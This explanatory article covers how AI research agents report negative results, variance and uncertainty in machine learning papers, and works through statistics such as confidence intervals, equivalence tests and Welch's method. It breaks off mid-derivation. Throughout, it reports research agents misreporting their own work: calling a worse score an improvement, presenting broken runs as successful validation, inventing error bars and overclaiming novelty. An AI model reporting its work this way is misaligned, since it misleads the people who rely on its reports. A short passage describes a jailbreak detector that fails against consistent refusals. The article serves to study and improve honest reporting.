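# How AI-written machine learning papers report negative results, variance and uncertainty

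## How AI systems write machine learning papers, and what an honest report contains

A machine learning paper describes a way of building or using a computer model, the experiments that tested it and the resulting scores. A *research agent* is an AI system that plans and runs such experiments and writes up the results with little or no human help. An *AI-written paper* is one whose experiments and text both came mainly from a research agent. Machine learning suits these agents because its experiments usually run entirely on a computer.

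Efforts to automate science long predate today's models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces them from DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred molecular structures from chemical data, to Adam, a robot that chose and performed its own experiments on yeast. Current research agents, which King calls "agentic scientific systems", run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They can search the literature, write and run code, and draft a report without laboratory work.

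Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond fabrication* that people who rely on an agent's report often never see the code, logs or intermediate files behind it. They depend on the paper to learn which hypotheses failed, how much scores vary between runs, and where the conclusions stop holding.

### One experiment, from idea to review

The AI Scientist, a research agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several university partners, is a well-documented example. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presented it in *Nature*. A longer preprint of the same work, under the same title (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), printed its prompts and the files from a sample run. Its language models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer agents use much stronger ones, but its sequence of steps is still a fair guide to how research agents work.

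The sample run concerned a familiar weakness of image classifiers. If most pictures of the digit 3 in the training data happen to be red, a classifier may learn to recognise red instead of the shape. The idea was to penalise the classifier during training whenever its error changed with the colour. The penalty is λ‖∂ℓ/∂α‖², where ℓ is the error, α controls the colour and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Before adopting an idea, the system searches a database of papers and drops proposals that are too similar to existing work.

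A second model then writes a program to test the idea, and the system executes it. One execution of an experiment, from start to final score, is a *run*. The system stores each attempt as a *node*, which contains the code, its plan, the scores, any error messages and a model's comments on the charts. The nodes branch into a tree across four stages: a first working version, tuning of the settings, the main experiments, and *ablations*, which remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes. For the papers the team submitted to a workshop, the budget allowed 21 nodes in the first stage and 12 in each of the others, so the system could make up to 57 attempts for a four-page paper. The code, logs and output files from this process make up the *run record*.

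Statistical weaknesses can start to go unreported while the experiments are still running. Between attempts, a model reviews the latest node and names its biggest problem. The prompt for this step includes the instruction "Never criticize the lack of statistical rigor", because the system will deal with it later. Lu and colleagues describe the system's tools for doing so, which are replication nodes that rerun an experiment with different random choices and aggregation nodes that plot the average and the spread. But the reviewing model leaves out statistical weaknesses it could have recorded during the search, so the paper depends on the later step having happened. The scores that the sample run exported from its second and third stages give one number per dataset for each method, with no measure of spread.

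At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising node, and the next stage builds on it. In the first stage of the sample run, three programs that applied the same idea reached accuracies of 0.6957, 0.9485 and 0.9555 on the group of pictures where the classifier did worst. A reader who sees only the last figure gets a very different impression of how reliably the idea works. The workshop paper that passed peer review, which reported a negative result, also involved human selection. It came from a pool of 25 ideas, and the team chose one of 8 experiments and one of 24 write-ups.

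The system also condenses. The writing model receives a shortened journal of the experiments, which another language model has prepared. The third stage of the sample run shows how a summary can part ways with the numbers. It compared ordinary training with three versions of the colour penalty on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, here with artificial warm and cool tints. Yamada and colleagues printed these scores:

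| Method | Accuracy on the worst group (higher is better) | Gap between overall and worst-group accuracy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.8092 | 0.1028 |
| Penalty, linear schedule | 0.8150 | 0.1015 |
| Penalty, cosine schedule | 0.7977 | 0.1033 |
| Penalty, "Multi-Scale" | 0.7110 | 0.1555 |

Multi-Scale came last on both measures, but the summary of chart feedback in the same file lists "reducing spurious correlations and improving robustness" among the method's strengths. A model that reads images had written five comments on the charts. One mentioned negative values for CIFAR-10 and a possible loss of performance, but the other four favoured Multi-Scale, and the summary repeated their view. The results on the other two datasets did not separate the methods, because all four scored 1.0 on both. A careful writer could have found the correct numbers in the file, but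 one who relied on the summary would have reported the opposite of what the experiment found.

The writing prompts require accuracy and forbid results that are absent from the logs. They also set a page limit, and one calls for removing figures that "do not effectively communicate meaningful patterns". That rule could easily exclude a chart on which the new method makes no difference. Writing can also add false details. One paper from an earlier mode of the system listed V100 graphics processors, though the experiments had run on H100s and the agent had no way to determine the hardware. Later revision can introduce more errors. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) sketches a case in which an agent, on its third round of revision, rewrites a results paragraph and types 84.8% where the data give an accuracy of 81.8%, while a later table still has the right value.

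The last step is an automated review, in which five copies of a language model each score the finished manuscript against conference guidelines and a further call merges the five reviews into a decision. The reviewer gets neither the code nor the logs. Yamada and colleagues withheld them to match the way human reviewers work. As a result, the reviewer cannot detect some faults. When the team read the code behind the paper that passed workshop review, they found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data.

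Even a reviewer that picks up a wrong number may barely lower its score. Nguyen and Bagci altered five numbers in the text of real papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper, then had language models review the altered papers. More than nine in ten reviews quoted the altered numbers, but the scores fell by at most about 3 points out of 100. An agent that revises its paper until the score stops rising would get almost no signal about such errors from the score.

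### The statistics a reader needs

Suppose an agent trains a classifier five times, changing only the *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training examples. The five accuracies are 82%, 80%, 84%, 81% and 83%. A baseline method, also run five times, averages 81% with the same spread.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Fixes the random choices in a run | Seed 1 gives 82, seed 2 gives 80 |
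| Average | Sum of the scores divided by their number, n | 410 / 5 = 82 |
| Standard deviation, s | How far single runs spread around their average | √(10 / 4) = 1.58 |
| Standard error | How uncertain the average itself is: s / √n | 1.58 / √5 = 0.71 |
| 95% confidence interval | A range from a method that covers the true average in 95% of repeated studies | 82 ± 2.78 × 0.71, or 80.0 to 84.0 |
| p-value | How often a difference at least this large would arise if the two methods were equally good | A difference of 1.0 with a standard error of 1.0 gives p = 0.35 |

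The 10 in the third row is the sum of the squared distances from the average, and the 4 is n − 1. The multiplier 2.78 is standard for five runs and shrinks towards 1.96 as the number of runs grows. The calculations for the interval and the p-value assume that the scores roughly follow a bell curve, which is hard to confirm with only five runs.

Readers easily confuse the standard deviation with the standard error because papers print both after a "±" sign. The same five runs can be reported as "82 ± 1.6" using the standard deviation or "82 ± 0.7" using the standard error. More runs shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation roughly the same. With 100 seeds, the average would be uncertain by only about 0.16, but a single new run could still differ from it by two points.

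The standard error also depends on what n counts. In one of their own experiments, Yamada and colleagues generated six papers at each computing budget, had the automated reviewer score each paper five times, and calculated the standard error over the 30 scores. We learn less about the next paper from five reviews of one paper than from reviews of five different papers. An error bar based on √30 is therefore probably too short as a guide to what new papers would score.

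The p-value is the easiest statistic to misread. Its calculation assumes that the two methods are equally good, so a p of 0.35 does not mean there is a 35% chance that they are. It also does not measure the size of an improvement, because with enough runs a trivial difference produces a tiny p. A large p does not show that two methods are the same. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.3 to 3.3 points, so five runs of each method are too few to show whether the new method is somewhat worse than the baseline or usefully better.

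The preprint on The AI Scientist contains this last mistake. Yamada and colleagues compared how often their automated reviewer and a panel of human reviewers matched conferences' accept-or-reject decisions. The rates were 0.691 for the automated reviewer and 0.660 for the humans, with p = 0.319, and they concluded that the two "achieve comparable accuracy". The absolute value of their test statistic was 1.00, so the difference was about as large as its standard error, some 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 3 points in favour of the humans to 9 points in favour of the machine, which is compatible with equal accuracy but also with a substantial advantage for the machine.

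### What an honest report contains

An honest report has to cover what failed, including the main hypothesis if the predicted improvement did not appear, and any variant or dataset on which the method did worse. An honest account of the CIFAR-10 experiment would clearly show Multi-Scale's drop of almost 10 points in worst-group accuracy.

An honest report also states how many seeds the agent used, what else changed from run to run, and how widely the scores spread. Someone who plans to train the model only once needs to know the spread, because it indicates how much worse than average that run might turn out.

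Separately, the report should show how precisely the experiment estimated an average or a difference, using a labeled standard error or confidence interval. Conferences already ask for this in their checklists. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) reproduces guidance that authors should state which source of variation an error bar captures, how they calculated it, and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error.

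Finally, an honest report includes the limits of its conclusions. The sample run tested small images with artificial colour cues. Even a clear success there would be little evidence about a medical classifier that has learned to recognise the scanner's brand, and the paper should include this caveat.

### Present, adequate and true

Each of these items needs three checks: whether the paper states it, whether the statement is adequate (complete and clear enough for a reader to use), and whether it matches the run record.

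In a hypothetical paper, the results table contains the entry "84.1 ± 0.6", with a note that this is the mean and standard deviation over five seeds. The error bar is present and adequately described, since the note gives the quantity and the number of runs. But the agent's working folder contains only one results file, from a single seed, with an accuracy of 84.1. No script calculates a standard deviation, and the value 0.6 appears nowhere in the folder. The writing model made it up because such tables usually include a standard deviation.

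A reviewer with only the manuscript would have every reason to give this paper full marks for statistical reporting. A second paper that reported "84.1" and said the figure came from one run would lose marks for its missing error bar, even though it was accurate. A third might report "84.1 ± 0.6" from five real runs without explaining what "± 0.6" means. That statement is true but inadequate, and one added phrase would fix it, whereas rewording can't fix the first paper because the agent would have to run the other four seeds.

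Errors in AI-written papers are often subtler than an invented number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced numbers in agent-written papers back to the agents' own files and found a standard deviation reported as an average error, and a single seed's score reported as an average over three seeds. Another paper reported using ten seeds, but the records showed nine. Searching the files for the printed value would not have caught the first two errors, because both numbers were in the files. To catch them, a checker has to find out which run produced the number and what it measured.

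## Negative, null and inconclusive results

Research ideas often fail, and a research agent can mishandle the failure in two ways. It can present the result as a success, or it can admit that the predicted improvement did not appear but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Studies of AI-written papers have found both mistakes. A wrong conclusion is harder to spot because the reader has to know what kind of failure occurred.

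### Four outcomes

Suppose an agent predicts that a new training method will raise a classifier's accuracy, and it considers any change under 1 point too small to matter. If the results do not support the prediction, the experiment has ended in one of four ways.

| Outcome | Example: new method minus baseline, with 95% confidence interval | What the agent can fairly write |
|---|---|---|
| The effect went the wrong way | −2.0 points (−3.1 to −0.9) | The method lowered accuracy |
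| A precise test detected no effect | 0.1 points (−0.5 to 0.7) | We detected no difference, and a gain of 1 point is unlikely |
| The test was too imprecise | 0.1 points (−3.4 to 3.6) | We cannot tell whether the method helps or harms |
| The run was broken | No usable number | We have not yet tested the method |

A *negative result* is a valid test in which the predicted effect did not appear or went the other way. It is also a *null result* if the test detected no difference from zero. An *inconclusive result* comes from a test too imprecise to distinguish a useful effect from no effect. Null and inconclusive results are easy to confuse because both have a large p-value and a confidence interval that contains zero. Readers need the width of the interval to distinguish them, so reporting only "p > 0.05" is not enough.

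King argues that an AI system should treat some results as inconclusive instead of deciding that every experiment supports or rejects a hypothesis. It should also work out what further measurement would settle the question. In the example above, that would mean running more seeds.

A broken run provides no evidence about the hypothesis. Some runs break visibly, as when a program crashes or an online service disconnects. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), in which agents try to discover the laws of simulated worlds, separates three kinds of failure. In an infrastructure failure, the run ends before the agent has an answer. In a representation failure, the agent finishes, but the grading program cannot parse its law. The study counts a scientific failure only when a readable law makes wrong predictions or misses the underlying mechanism. It still reports the other failures because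 they matter to anyone who wants to rely on the system. An AI-written paper could likewise report a run that exhausted the computer's memory without counting it as evidence against the method.

Other runs fail without raising an error. The AI Scientist labels each attempt "buggy" or "non-buggy". According to Yamada and colleagues, an attempt counts as buggy if the code raises an error or if the model that reads the charts finds a problem with them. The label is therefore a poor guide to whether the test was valid, since a sound experiment with a missing legend can count as buggy, while a program that runs smoothly on the wrong data counts as non-buggy.

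Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe two silent failures of this kind. They gave language-model agents four machine learning ideas to take from hypothesis to finished paper. In one case, the agents tested the hypothesis even though their baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks, which made any comparison with it meaningless. In another, the plan called for a complicated planning method, but training ran into time limits after 1% of its steps, so the coding agent substituted a simpler, standard method. If the substitute had scored badly, a reader unaware of the change would have taken this as a negative result for the original idea, even though it had not been tested.

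### Testing for no useful difference

An *equivalence test* can show that two methods perform equally well to within a chosen margin, which an ordinary significance test can't do. The researcher first sets the margin at the largest difference that would not matter in practice, here 1 point in either direction. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a true difference of −1 or lower and a true difference of +1 or higher. If both differences are ruled out at the 5% level, the data support *practical equivalence*.

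A quicker way to reach the same verdict is to see whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −1 and +1. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error at its own end. Two experiments that observe the same difference of 0.3 points can come out differently:

| | Imprecise experiment | Precise experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Observed difference | 0.3 | 0.3 |
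| Standard error | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary p-value, against zero | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Test against −1 | (0.3 + 1) / 0.9 = 1.44, p = 0.07 | (0.3 + 1) / 0.3 = 4.33, p < 0.001 |
| Test against +1 | (1 − 0.3) / 0.9 = 0.78, p = 0.22 | (1 − 0.3) / 0.3 = 2.33, p = 0.01 |
| 90% interval | 0.3 ± 1.645 × 0.9, or −1.2 to 1.8 | 0.3 ± 1.645 × 0.3, or −0.2 to 0.8 |
| Conclusion | Inconclusive | Practically equivalent |

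With only a few runs, both intervals would be somewhat wider.

Neither ordinary p-value is significant, and the less informative experiment has the larger one. An agent that treats a high p-value as proof of no effect can therefore place more confidence in the result of the less informative experiment.

King makes the related point that a negative result is interpretable only if the experiment was sensitive enough to detect the predicted effect. Suppose the new method improved the score by 1 point. An experiment with a standard error of 0.9 would miss that gain about four times in five, while one with a standard error of 0.3 would miss it about one time in twelve. If single runs had a standard deviation of 1.58, as in the earlier five-seed example, a standard error of 0.9 would require about 6 runs of each method and a standard error of 0.3 about 56.

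The conclusion also depends on the margin. With a margin of half a point, the precise experiment would be inconclusive too, because its interval reaches 0.8. An agent should fix the margin before seeing the results, because choosing it afterward could make almost any difference look negligible. A real difference can still count as practical equivalence. If the standard error were 0.1, the 90% interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.5, which indicates an improvement too small to matter.

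*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language models predict that an effect will be absent. Bao, Wu and colleagues gave 26 models the background and central puzzle of preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked for hypotheses. Human authors had predicted no effect in only 0.8% of the papers, and every model did so far less often. In 90.6% of the papers where the human authors had predicted no effect, none of the models did. The study applied equivalence tests to its own claims that an effect was absent. It left out machine learning papers, so the rates may not carry over to them. If they do, a null result will usually contradict what a research agent predicted, and the agent will have had little reason to plan the equivalence margin or the number of runs needed to interpret it.

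### Failures written up as successes

*The AI Scientist* (2024), which introduced the system of the same name, describes a manuscript in which an early version of the system reported a worse result as an improvement. The manuscript was about diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. The system had split the model's network into two branches and measured how far the generated points departed from the true pattern, so a lower number was better. On a dataset shaped like a dinosaur, the measure fell from 0.989 to 0.862, and the manuscript correctly reported a 12.8% reduction. On a dataset of two crescent moons, the manuscript reported a "3.3% improvement" even though the measure had risen from 0.090 to 0.093.

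The developers found that the main results table matched the experimental logs exactly, so the only error was the word "improvement". A reader who knew that lower was better could have caught it by comparing the two values. The system's automated reviewer apparently missed it. Its summary described the paper as "demonstrating improvements in sample quality", and it recommended rejection for other reasons, with none of the five weaknesses it listed concerning the moons result. Even "slightly worse" might overstate the result, since a change of 0.003 could easily be chance. The manuscript did state that the new method needed more computation, and the developers say the system often reports the drawbacks of its ideas openly.

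Trehan and Chopra saw the same optimism in agents built on models from 2025. When the agents evaluated experiments and outlined papers, they "consistently reported success despite clear failures". A forum post by Trehan and Chopra, also titled *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, gives examples. In some runs the average prediction error was exactly zero, which nearly always means that a program has compared something with itself or with dummy data. In others, the reward signal was only a placeholder. The agents described the outputs of these broken runs as "successful hypothesis validation".

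Trehan and Chopra traced part of the problem to the evaluating agent's reliance on reports written during the experiments. It did not check the raw logs, so it treated another agent's optimistic summary as evidence. The "Multi-Scale" colour penalty described earlier was credited with undeserved strengths in much the same way. During writing, the agents went further and claimed "the first ever paper" on a subject or "seminal contributions". The study covers only four ideas, each implemented once or twice, and Trehan and Chopra did not count the failures, so it shows that agents do this but not how often.

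In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote papers, and a reviewer re-ran each of five drafts. One draft tested whether adding embeddings (lists of numbers that represent an item's content) improved a model's predictions. As planned controls, the agent shuffled the embeddings so that they no longer carried useful information, and also tried other random seeds. These controls changed the results as much as the real embeddings did, so the experiment gave no reason to credit the embeddings with the gain.

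The draft's abstract presented the gain anyway. Before seeing the results, the agent had written a rule for when to qualify such a claim, but it did not apply it. Every number in the draft was reproducible, and the regenerated paper matched the submitted one byte for byte. The agent restated its main result only after the review, as "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established", which is accurate wording for an experiment that failed to separate an effect from noise.

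### Negative results that passed review

Agents can also write papers whose main finding is that an idea did not work. The AI Scientist's workshop paper is the best-known example. Its title is "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization", and it concerns a network's ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The agent trained networks to evaluate short arithmetic expressions such as "3+4", with 1,000 expressions for training and 200 for testing. It added a penalty for large changes in the network's internal representation from one symbol to the next:

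L = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖²

Here T is the length of the expression and hₜ is the representation at step t. The agent expected smoother representations to help with unseen combinations. A heavier penalty made the representations smoother, but test accuracy did not rise and sometimes fell. The abstract introduces this result with "Contrary to our expectations".

Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) reports that an AI-written paper received reviewers' scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. It was one of three papers that the team submitted to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The team had agreed in advance to withdraw any successful paper, so the organisers did not carry out the final review, which could have overturned the scores. According to Yamada and colleagues, the organisers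 said they would in all likelihood have accepted the paper. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions.

The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", made it easier to admit failure because it encourages authors to study negative outcomes. The team gave this theme to the system that generated the ideas, and the writing prompts included a version made for negative results. The paper therefore shows that an agent can report a failed hypothesis plainly when its instructions invite one. It is weaker evidence about what the agent would do if a venue expected improvements.

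The result is also weak evidence against the idea, because the experiment did not properly test it. The overlap between test and training data mentioned earlier made the test a poor measure of how the network handled new combinations, so a penalty designed to help with them had little chance to show a benefit. The code also applied the penalty to the network's input embeddings, while the paper's description suggests a later layer. The reviewers praised the clear account of why the method failed, but they could not have learned about these problems from the text.

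In an appendix to a paper framed around failure, the agent made the opposite of the usual error and reported an apparent success as a null result. The appendix compares the basic network with one that has an attention mechanism, a component that lets a network focus on relevant parts of its input. The chart shows the attention version reaching 100% accuracy, far above the basic network, but the agent described the two as similar and concluded that attention does not help. The team suspected that the paper's overall conclusion had influenced the chart's caption. They also found that the perfect score was due in large part to the task being easy.

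The other accepted paper, from Trehan and Chopra's project, appeared at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. The agents tried to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They expected a model to answer such prompts inconsistently, so they used *semantic entropy*, a measure of how much repeated answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. Ten differently worded versions of the same refusal, for example, would score zero.

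The semantic entropy detector failed its early tests. According to the post on the project, the system then switched from asking whether the method works to asking why it fails. The answer became the paper's title, "The Consistency Confound". A well-aligned model tends to refuse harmful requests with the same stock phrases. The method treats consistent answers as a sign that nothing is wrong, so better safety training makes the attack harder to detect.

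Three AI reviewers scored the paper 4, 6 and 4, and a human reviewer gave it a 4, which amounted to a borderline accept. The human reviewer described a "clear and reproducible failure mode" but wanted alternatives or remedies. One AI reviewer also listed "no positive alternative proposed" among the weaknesses. The paper passed the conference's code audit, so it is stronger evidence than the workshop paper, whose faults the team found only when they read the code.

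But people helped make this paper honest. Trehan and Chopra rated the experiments and the writing as at least 95% AI work, yet they chose the idea, gave extra instructions during the experiments and toned down overoptimistic claims in the draft. They also report that nobody flagged degenerate output in this project until a person intervened. The accepted version shows what agents can produce with an attentive editor; the same agents' unedited drafts presented their results more favorably.

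### A society of 936 agents

The complete output of a large group of agents is better evidence of how agents usually report failure than single papers chosen for submission, which reveal little about it. *A Society of AI Scientists* provides such output. A team led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall posted the preprint on the research site alphaXiv in November 2026. The figures here come from Maier's (2026) detailed account of the preprint, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

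For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by human laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. The experiment began with one laboratory and grew to five, then 35. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents produced 936 studies with code and data. Most of the studies trained or probed language models with at most 14 billion parameters, small enough for others to re-run the experiments. The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from.

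Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, and agents cited them as often. Only 22.6% of all 936 studies (about 212) reported support for their main hypothesis. The rest did not necessarily find clear negative results, since a mixed or inconclusive outcome also fails to support a hypothesis. Even so, such a low share would be unlikely if the community routinely hid its failures. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents also publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in total and often within hours of posting a headline result.

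A smaller project, *A Society of Researchers* (2026), removes the penalty for failure in a different way. Its agents earn credit when a proposal wins funding, and a proposal to test a claim can win funding whether or not the claim holds up. The resulting papers include negative results and a failed prediction. When several laboratories that had not exchanged messages tested the same claim and disagreed, the society recorded its position as split and opened a call for work to settle the question. This is close to what King recommends for inconclusive evidence. However, the project had completed only a few rounds, and nobody outside it had yet reviewed its papers.

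The agents in the larger society were much worse at explaining what their null results meant. Of 552 abstracts with null results, about 375 (68%) disclosed a non-significant result but treated it as proof that no effect existed, a mistake that equivalence tests are meant to prevent.

They also mistook infrastructure faults for discoveries. In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A rate limit caps how many requests an online service will accept in a given period. For example, a model might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly in its first round. By the fifth round, the service might refuse 60 of the 100 requests, while the model still gets 80% of the other 40 right. If the script marks refused requests as wrong answers, the chart would match its data file but show accuracy dropping from 80% to 32%, even though the model is as good as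 before.

### Disclosing a null result and interpreting it

An experiment might find a difference of 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.9. One agent writes, "The new method has no effect on accuracy." Another writes, "We detected no difference, but the data are compatible with a loss of 1.2 points or a gain of 1.8." Both sentences disclose the null result, so both would satisfy a checklist that only requires papers to report negative findings, but the evidence supports only the second. The first agent could correct its sentence without running more experiments, because it already has the numbers it needs.

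Some misreadings come from generalizing too far from a few negative results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an agent looked for useful signals inside a model that makes predictions from tables of data. It tried a few, found that they did not work and concluded that no such signals existed. Viet Nguyen, an expert who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". Even perfectly precise tests of those few signals would provide little evidence about the ones the agent had not tried.

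A null result can also be accurate but nearly uninformative. One of the five drafts in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* tested an adjustment that had very little to correct, so the reviewer judged the absence of an effect largely predictable. The agent had reported its numbers accurately, but to interpret them it would have had to explain that the experiment gave the adjustment almost no chance to help. Rewording the draft can't fix that weakness. The agent would need a dataset with a larger error to correct, just as the agents with the rate-limit errors would need to repeat the failed requests.

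These distinctions matter more as agents build on one another's work. King values negative results partly because they keep researchers from repeating failures. But an abstract that wrongly reports "no effect" can steer later agents away from an idea that works, and in a community that cites negative results as readily as positive ones, that error can spread as widely as a false positive.

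## Variation between runs

The width of a confidence interval distinguishes a null result from an inconclusive one, and that width depends on how much scores vary when someone repeats the experiment. An agent can repeat an experiment by retraining the same model with a new seed, scoring the same model on new questions, or starting the whole project again from its instructions, and each method captures a different part of the uncertainty.

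### What each kind of repeat measures

| Source of variation | What to repeat | What the spread shows |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Training, from new random starting values | How much depends on where training began |
| Data order | Training, with the examples shuffled differently | How much depends on the order of the examples |
| Data split | Training and testing, on a new division of the data | How much depends on which examples fell into each part |
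| Tuning | The whole search for settings such as the learning rate | How much depends on luck in that search |
| Finite test set | Scoring, on fresh test items | How well the score stands for all items of that kind |
| AI judge | Judging the same outputs again | How consistent the judge is |
| Research agent | The whole project, from the same instructions | How different the paper could have been |

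One seed often sets both the initial weights and the data order, so the spread across five runs with different seeds combines the variation from both. If the agent tuned its method once and kept the same data split throughout, that spread does not include variation from tuning or from the choice of split.

Changing only the random seed can alter results a great deal in some experiments and hardly at all in others, and a single run can't show which case applies. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, cite an experiment in which Jesse Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained model 2,100 times, changed only the seed, and got substantially different results. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which looks for the attention heads (small components of a language model) that produce a given behaviour, shows both cases in a control experiment that switches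 off randomly chosen heads. On the model Pythia 1B, the original seed gave a reading of 36.05%, against a baseline of 4.05%, while eight other seeds averaged 8.02% and none exceeded 28.30%. On the model OLMo 1B, the original seed's reading was at the median of a very narrow range.

A single seed is sometimes defensible. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts one for a speed measurement if repeated batches limit the error. It rejects a single seed for a 2-point gain in accuracy from training, because variation between seeds dominates a difference of that size. Measuring the same trained model again does not show what a second training run would have produced.

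Scores can also vary when the model stays the same, because language models make random choices as they generate answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each, without retraining them. On small mathematics tests, the standard deviation reached 15 percentage points. Each question on such a test is worth 2.5 to 3.3 points, so a few lucky answers can change how models rank.

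An AI judge adds noise and usually bias to the scores it gives, and repeating a review with the same judge reveals only the noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers, then had each agent review all of them on a scale from 0 to 10. Codex gave an average score of 2.89, Claude Code 3.95 and Kimi Code 5.69. If Kimi Code had reviewed each paper five times, the error bars might have been small even though its scores were generous.

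*TruthInsightBench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, uses one run per agent and one AI judge, so it does not claim to establish the exact order of agents with similar scores. But it treats the gap of 38 to 40 points between the agents' strongest and weakest skills as far larger than any plausible noise.

The research agent can vary more than any of these. Given the same instructions twice, it may choose a different hypothesis, baseline or way of preparing the data, so each paper reports only one of the studies it might have run. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave an agent built on GPT-5 five tasks from prominent conference papers, with the published method removed, and ran each task three times. The agent beat the supplied baselines in only one of the 15 runs, in which it also beat the human researchers' published method. Someone who read only a write-up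 of that run would not know that the agent had failed to beat the baselines in the other 14.

How much variation between whole projects matters depends on the claim. If a paper claims that a method works, the relevant evidence is repeated runs of that method, even if the agent was unlikely to think of it. A claim that an agent can do research needs evidence from repeated whole projects, and five seeds within one paper can't replace them.

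### What "±" stands for

Suppose a new method scores 71.2, 73.9 and 72.4 on three seeds, and a baseline scores 70.8, 72.1 and 71.0. An agent can summarise these six numbers in several ways:

| | New method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| Standard deviation | ± 1.4 | ± 0.7 |
| Standard error | ± 0.8 | ± 0.4 |
| 95% confidence interval | ± 3.4 | ± 1.7 |
| Lowest to highest | 71.2 to 73.9 | 70.8 to 72.1 |

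Readers can't interpret a "±" unless the paper names the quantity it reports, because the same results can be correctly reported in several ways. With standard errors, a new method might score 72.5 ± 0.8 against a baseline's 71.3 ± 0.4. The two ranges barely touch, so the new method looks clearly better. With 95% intervals, the same scores become 72.5 ± 3.4 and 71.3 ± 1.7, and the baseline's range lies entirely inside the new method's.

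Labels solve this problem even when a paper mixes several kinds of error bar. In one figure, Garikaparthi and colleagues use a shaded band for a 95% confidence interval in one panel and bars for the lowest and highest of three runs in another, and the caption identifies both. Without the caption, a reader could easily mistake the bars for confidence intervals.

A submission checklist reproduced in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) warns against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. For example, an error rate of 0.5% ± 0.8 would include negative values. In such a case, the individual scores or an asymmetric interval would serve readers better.

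A paper also has to state what it repeated. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studies errors in the memory that an agent writes for itself, had 15 runs from only three seeds. Runs with the same seed were so alike that the paper counted all 15 as about four independent observations, so an error bar based on √15 would be about half the correct length. Three seeds were also too few to show how much the seed mattered. It appeared to account for 2.0% of the variance in a sample with three seeds and 68.8% in one with nine.

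### Three runs against three

In the example, the new method's average is 1.2 points higher than the baseline's. *Welch's method*, a standard way to compare the averages of two groups that may have different spreads, estimates how uncertain that gain is. It starts from the variances (the squared standard deviations), which are 1.83 for the new method and 0.49 for the baseline.

Standard error of the gain = √(1.83/3 + 0.49/3) = √(0.610 + 0.163) = 0.88

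Degrees of freedom = (0.610 + 0.163)² / (0.610²/2 + 0.163²/2) = 3.0

95% interval = 1.2 ± 3.18 × 0.88, or −1.6 to 4.0

*Degrees of freedom* measure how much information the runs provide about the spread. With three degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 3.18 instead of the large-sample 1.96, and the difference accounts for more than a third of the interval's width.

The p-value is 0.27, and the interval includes both a loss and a useful gain, so the result is inconclusive. The agent can report the average gain of 1.2 points, but it can't claim that the new method outperforms the baseline or that the two are equal.

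The agent might get a narrower interval from the same runs by pairing them. If each run of one method used the same data split and data order as the corresponding run of the other, the agent can subtract the scores pair by pair. The three gains are 0.4, 1.8 and 1.4 points, and their mean has a standard error of 0.42. With two degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 4.30, so the interval runs from −0.6 to 3.0, which is much narrower than the unpaired interval but still contains zero.

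*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a tutorial for engineering and computer science students, recommends this kind of pairing. Pairing helps only if the paired runs share conditions that affect the score. Two programs that both use seed 1 can still draw unrelated initial weights if their networks have different shapes. The agent should also decide to pair before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could pick whichever interval looks better.

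### How many runs are enough

A researcher can estimate the necessary number of runs in advance. Let σ be the standard deviation of single runs, which we assume is the same for both methods, and let δ be the true gain. With n runs of each method, the standard error of the difference is:

√(σ²/n + σ²/n) = σ√(2/n)

A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a gain when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gain were exactly that large, the observed difference would fall short half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, known as 80% *power*, the true gain has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. This gives:

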